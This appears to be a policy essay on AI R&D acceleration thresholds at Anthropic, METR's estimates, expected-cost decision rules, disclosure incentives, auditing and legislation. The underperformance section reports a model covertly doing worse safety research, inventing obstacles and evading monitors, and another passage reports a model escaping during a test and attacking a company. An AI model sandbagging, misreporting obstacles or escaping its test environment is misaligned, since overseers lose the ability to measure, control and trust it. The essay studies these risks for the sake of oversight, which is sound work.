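The threshold dispute at Anthropic depends as much on the baseline as on the recent pace of progress. METR compared the past year with the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025. Anthropic's policy requires a comparison with the fastest pace the company sustained without much help from AI. If that pace was, hypothetically, 20% above the average, the acceleration would fall from 1.9 to about 1.6 (1.9 ÷ 1.2). But if AI was already helping noticeably in 2025, METR's baseline is too fast and the true acceleration is larger.

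Other choices affect the estimate just as much. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. In Anthropic's example, where a normal year brings a ninefold gain, an acceleration of 1.4 means a gain of about 22-fold, 1.9 means 65-fold and 2 means 81-fold.

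AECI is a proxy for research progress, roughly as proxy cost is for a finished chip. Much of METR's evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so it is uncertain how far the acceleration extends to messier work. Bot Mutiny says METR gave two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, making its recent progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case its own scores may be the better guide.

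Staff productivity is an even looser proxy. After reports that Mythos had made Anthropic's employees four times as productive, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked what question the company had given them and how long they had spent answering it. Even a real fourfold gain would not double the pace of progress. In a simplified version of Cotra's calculation, people and computing power contribute equally to better algorithms, so four times the labour makes algorithms improve √4 = 2 times as fast. Algorithmic efficiency then grows ninefold in a year instead of the normal threefold. Computing power still grows threefold, so the total gain is 27-fold instead of ninefold, which is 1.5 times the normal pace because 27 = 9^1.5.

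To reach 81-fold, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold, three times as fast as normal, which would take nine times the labour. Cotra estimates that Anthropic now needs an uplift of about ten times to progress at double its old pace, because the easiest improvements have already been made. Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about twelve times. These figures are surprisingly close, but both are rough, and Cotra's depends on how much computing power matters in research.

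A developer that buys twice as many processors may progress faster without any help from AI. According to Lorica, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration at Anthropic. Google DeepMind gave computing power as one of its reasons for Argon's high score. Outsiders can't check either claim because the companies keep the figures secret.

### Weak tests and models that hold back

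A safety test that doesn't get the best out of a model shows what a reduced version can do, like a replication of AlphaChip without pre-training. In the kernel test, Opus 4.6 scored 427x with a new set of supporting tools, more than double its result with Anthropic's standard ones. With only the standard tools, the same model would have stayed below the 300x mark.

The two errors have opposite effects on the developer. Testers who undertrain AlphaChip judge Google's claim too harshly, so Google has good reason to object. When a developer tests its own model with weak tools, the model looks safer than it is, and nobody at the company loses anything by leaving the error in place. Outsiders often lack the time to correct it. METR, for example, had ten working days of access to Mythos 5.1 and based its assessment mainly on Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire, one interview and scores on 212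 benchmarks.

Unlike a chip placement program, a language model may adjust its effort to the purpose of the test. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, from November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks that differed in their stated purpose. The model completed about 16% of the graded items when the work was presented as capabilities research and about 10% when it was presented as safety research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no gap.

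Suppose a developer had set its capability threshold at 15% on this test (an invented figure). GPT-6 Astra would have stayed below the threshold under the safety description but crossed it under the other.

OpenAI linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts about tasks such as teaching models to evade monitors, and it thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of them. It didn't find that the model was trying to hide its abilities from a threshold test. But OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, the gap grew during reinforcement learning, and the company couldn't identify the exact cause. A developer therefore can't assume that a low score reflects a lack of ability.

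OpenAI's matched tasks also suggest a remedy, which is to run every threshold test under several descriptions and use the highest score. Developers could also fine-tune a copy of the model on similar tasks, since training that rewards good work makes it harder for the model to underperform on purpose. Neither method would catch a model that recognises a test however the testers describe it.

### Why the burden of proof moves

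A journal editor can reject a paper that lacks good evidence for a claimed capability, and little harm follows. A developer that waits for equally good evidence before acting may by then have released a dangerous model or started using it to build the next one.

Let p be the probability that a model has crossed a threshold. C1 is the cost of applying safeguards that turn out to be needless, and C2 is the cost of leaving them out when the danger is real. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C1, and not acting has an expected cost of p × C2. Acting is cheaper when p × C2 is larger than (1 − p) × C1, which gives the rule:

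**act if p > C1 ÷ (C1 + C2)**

If missing the danger costs 20 times as much as needless safeguards, the bar is 1 ÷ 21, or about 5%.

| Cost of a miss, compared with a false alarm | Act if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|
| One nineteenth | 95% |
| Equal | 50% |
| 5 times | 17% |
| 20 times | 4.8% |
| 100 times | 1% |

The first row roughly describes how a cautious journal behaves, while a safety team should usually use a row near the bottom. So a lack of proof that a model is superhuman doesn't mean that it is below the threshold. At a bar of 5%, a developer can skip the safeguards only if it is more than 95% sure that the model is below the threshold.

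If the uncertainty around METR's estimate of 1.9 follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that Anthropic's pace had doubled is roughly 40%. A sceptic might give METR's main analysis only a one-in-four chance of being the right one, and assume that otherwise the pace had not doubled. That would lower the chance to 10%, which is still twice the 5% bar.

This doesn't settle whether Anthropic made the wrong decision, because the right ratio of C2 to C1 is also in dispute. METR judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low, so missing the threshold by a few months might have done little harm. The rule also assumes that the safeguards work. If they prevent only half the harm, the effective C2 is 10 times C1, and the bar rises to about 9%.

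A developer can also phase in safeguards. Keeping complete logs of how AI takes part in developing new models is much less burdensome than pausing development, so a developer should start logging at a much lower probability. Anthropic's policy says it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds that trigger less demanding measures.

A developer that follows the rule will often raise false alarms. If the probability is exactly 5% each time, about 19 out of 20 alarms will be false. Critics should not treat each false alarm as a failure, but developers should expect their staff to start ignoring alarms.

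Companies already use this kind of reasoning for other dangers. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped onto the internet during a test and attacked another company, and Fortune (2026) quoted experts who thought it might have crossed OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI rated that generation of models High, but for its next frontier model it concluded that it could not "rule out" Critical capabilities. That standard puts the burden of proof on whoever claims the model is safe. Anthropic's rule for AI R&D divides the burden. The company has to "observe or expect" that the pace has doubled, but AI only has to be a plausible cause.

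#### Objections that lose their force

Some good objections to a claim of superhuman design matter much less for safety. Simulated annealing and commercial software beat AlphaChip on most public designs, so a chip company may have little reason to buy it. But an AI system that can do dangerous work is still a risk even if an older program could do the work better, unless the people who might misuse the system already have that program.

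A comparison is unfair if only one side may keep the best of many attempts. When testing an AI against a capability threshold, however, the developer should allow as many attempts as a real user could afford, at least where software can recognise a success. High computing costs count against a placement program when a rival beats it in 20 minutes. In AI research, high costs provide safety only while nobody can pay them, and AI can meet Anthropic's threshold even if it costs five times as much as the company's staff.

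A model doesn't need to be superhuman to have a large effect. OpenAI's work on AMD's circuits may show only that AI can do what good engineers would have done with more time. If AI could do only what good AI researchers would have done with more time, a developer could still progress much faster by running thousands of copies of the model.

### What companies write for different readers

A developer has commercial reasons to describe the same model as brilliant to customers and limited to regulators. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic's launch announcement, says the models answered two unsolved questions about black holes, created three working electronic devices, and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. In its safety assessment, Anthropic decided that the same models did not trigger the AI R&D threshold.

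The claims in both documents can be true. A model can solve selected problems very well without being able to replace a research department, just as AI can improve some of AMD's circuits and still fail most of a chip-design benchmark. Anyone who reads only one of the two documents will be misled.

The wording of Anthropic's August risk report is a clearer example. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the public version as saying that AI was making the company's research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one of the leading indicators implied 1.97. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public sentence was defensible. But it left out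 how close the estimate was to 2, which a reader applying a 5% rule would most want to know.

Anthropic told investors something different, Cotra reports. In its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, it said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. A company can be sued for leaving important risks out of such a filing, so it has a reason to mention even those it considers uncertain. Requiring safety reports to state a probability could have a similar effect.

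Koray Kavukcuoglu, an executive at Google DeepMind, called AI that helps to build its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains, The News International reported on 29 November. But a month earlier, the company had found no significant speed-up. The situation may have changed in between, or AI may have contributed a lot to the gains without changing the overall pace. Publishing the index behind the October finding would help to show which explanation is right.

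Companies can have incentives to overstate danger as well as to understate it. An alarming safety report can advertise a powerful model, and a company that wants stricter regulation may benefit from describing its technology as dangerous. Readers therefore can't assume that the most worrying statement is the honest one.

Developers can also change their thresholds. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for AI R&D among the changes. A company has good reasons to improve a definition that proved vague. But Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects developers to change or ignore a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and argues that they should honour it anyway. A developer that changes a threshold should report its verdict under both the old and new versions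 for at least a year.

### Comparing with people or measuring effects

The best argument for comparing AI with people is that a developer can test a new model against its engineers before giving it any important work. The developer can measure the model's effect on progress only after that effect has occurred. OpenAI's framework describes the superhuman research scientist as a leading indicator and the fivefold speed-up as a lagging one. A comparison also measures the model itself, whereas the pace of progress depends on budgets, staff and luck.

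But such comparisons are expensive and hard to interpret. *RE-Bench* and METR's later work show that the winner can depend on the time limit, the choice of experts and the type of task. The post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that OpenAI doesn't define "superhuman research-scientist", although AI already beats people at some narrow research tasks. A threshold that requires full replacement can also miss large effects because, as METR noted in its May review, AI could speed up research substantially long before it automates all of it. If people had to do only the last 5% of the work, a developer could still truthfully say that its model can't replace them.

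Measuring effects avoids these problems. The pace of progress reflects AI's contribution whether AI is better than an expert, merely cheaper, or good at some tasks and bad at others. The danger of automated research also comes from its pace, which leaves safety work and government less time to keep up. The main drawbacks are that effects take time to appear, AI's contribution is hard to separate from other causes, and the data is secret.

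The effects-based threshold probably defines the danger better, while comparisons with people are better as early warnings. At Anthropic, the acceleration estimate came close to the threshold while the company still rated its models well below its researchers, so a developer that used only the comparison would have had no warning. A sensible policy would apply the strongest safeguards if there is a substantial chance that the developer has passed either threshold, and start preparing when models match experts at a few important research tasks under equal budgets.

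### Outside auditors

Companies keep research data as secret as Google keeps its chip blocks, so an auditor has to see evidence that the public can't. METR's work at Anthropic shows how much the terms can vary:

| METR's work in 2026 | Evidence | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 evaluation, September | Benchmark scores, questionnaire, one interview, some testing | Could review and edit the text |
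| Review of misalignment risk, October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Could veto or redact, but redacted nothing |
| Acceleration assessment, November | Eleven weeks with internal data and staff | Could redact, and removed most of the key evidence |

METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help rival developers. This is much better than Google's handling of its blind study, because an outside group has seen the data and reported its conclusions. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement on the points that matter most, including how much of the acceleration is due to AI.

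The terms of the October review were worse on paper, since Anthropic could have blocked publication entirely. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say they made only minor changes after feedback and kept all their conclusions. They also expect different terms in future. A veto right does damage even if nobody uses it, because readers would never learn about a blocked review.

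Anthropic's policy has a related weakness. It requires a full outside review of a risk report only if the report is significantly redacted and covers a model Anthropic has judged to be over the AI R&D threshold. If Anthropic wrongly judges a model to be below the threshold, the review that might catch the mistake isn't mandatory. Anthropic invited METR in anyway, and its oversight trust can also demand a review. A better rule would require an outside review whenever a developer comes close to a threshold. According to the post criticising OpenAI's red line, self-improvement was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 system card with no outside evaluator.

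Auditing may soon become standard. On 3 December 2026 Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, as part of a voluntary accord they signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before they know those standards.

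How useful these audits are will depend on details that came up in the AlphaChip dispute. Auditors should be able to choose the baseline for the pace of progress, rerun a sample of the tests with their own tools, and see failed runs and the total computing power used. They also need to examine verdicts that a model is below a threshold, since those verdicts let a company proceed. If the company edits or redacts the audit, the auditor should be free to say so and to publish a probability that the model has crossed the threshold.

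### Laws that depend on superhuman ability

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. California's law mainly covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so applying it doesn't require deciding whether a model is superhuman. Training compute is a crude proxy for danger, but companies can calculate it in advance.

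The US government has also adopted the word "superintelligence" without setting a capability threshold for it. In November, the law firm Arnold & Porter explained that an executive order of September 2026 told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence" but didn't change the legal definition. The term can therefore refer to an ordinary chatbot in American government documents.

According to Reason, in September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent systems and systems with certain "precursor" traits. It has not become law.

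Any such ban has to specify whom a system must outperform, at which tasks and with what resources. If one task is enough, the ban covers chess programs. If a system has to beat the best experts at everything, the ban may apply only after the system is already dangerous. Precursor traits can help, provided a laboratory can test for them before a company releases the system.

The standard of proof matters as much as the definition. Criminal courts convict only when there is no reasonable doubt. They don't define this as a percentage, but it is probably close to the 95% in the first row of the decision table. If prosecutors had to prove to that standard that a system was superhuman, enforcement would usually come too late to prevent harm. A licensing system could instead require developers to show, before training or release, that their model is probably below the threshold. The required probability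 could depend on how serious a mistake would be.
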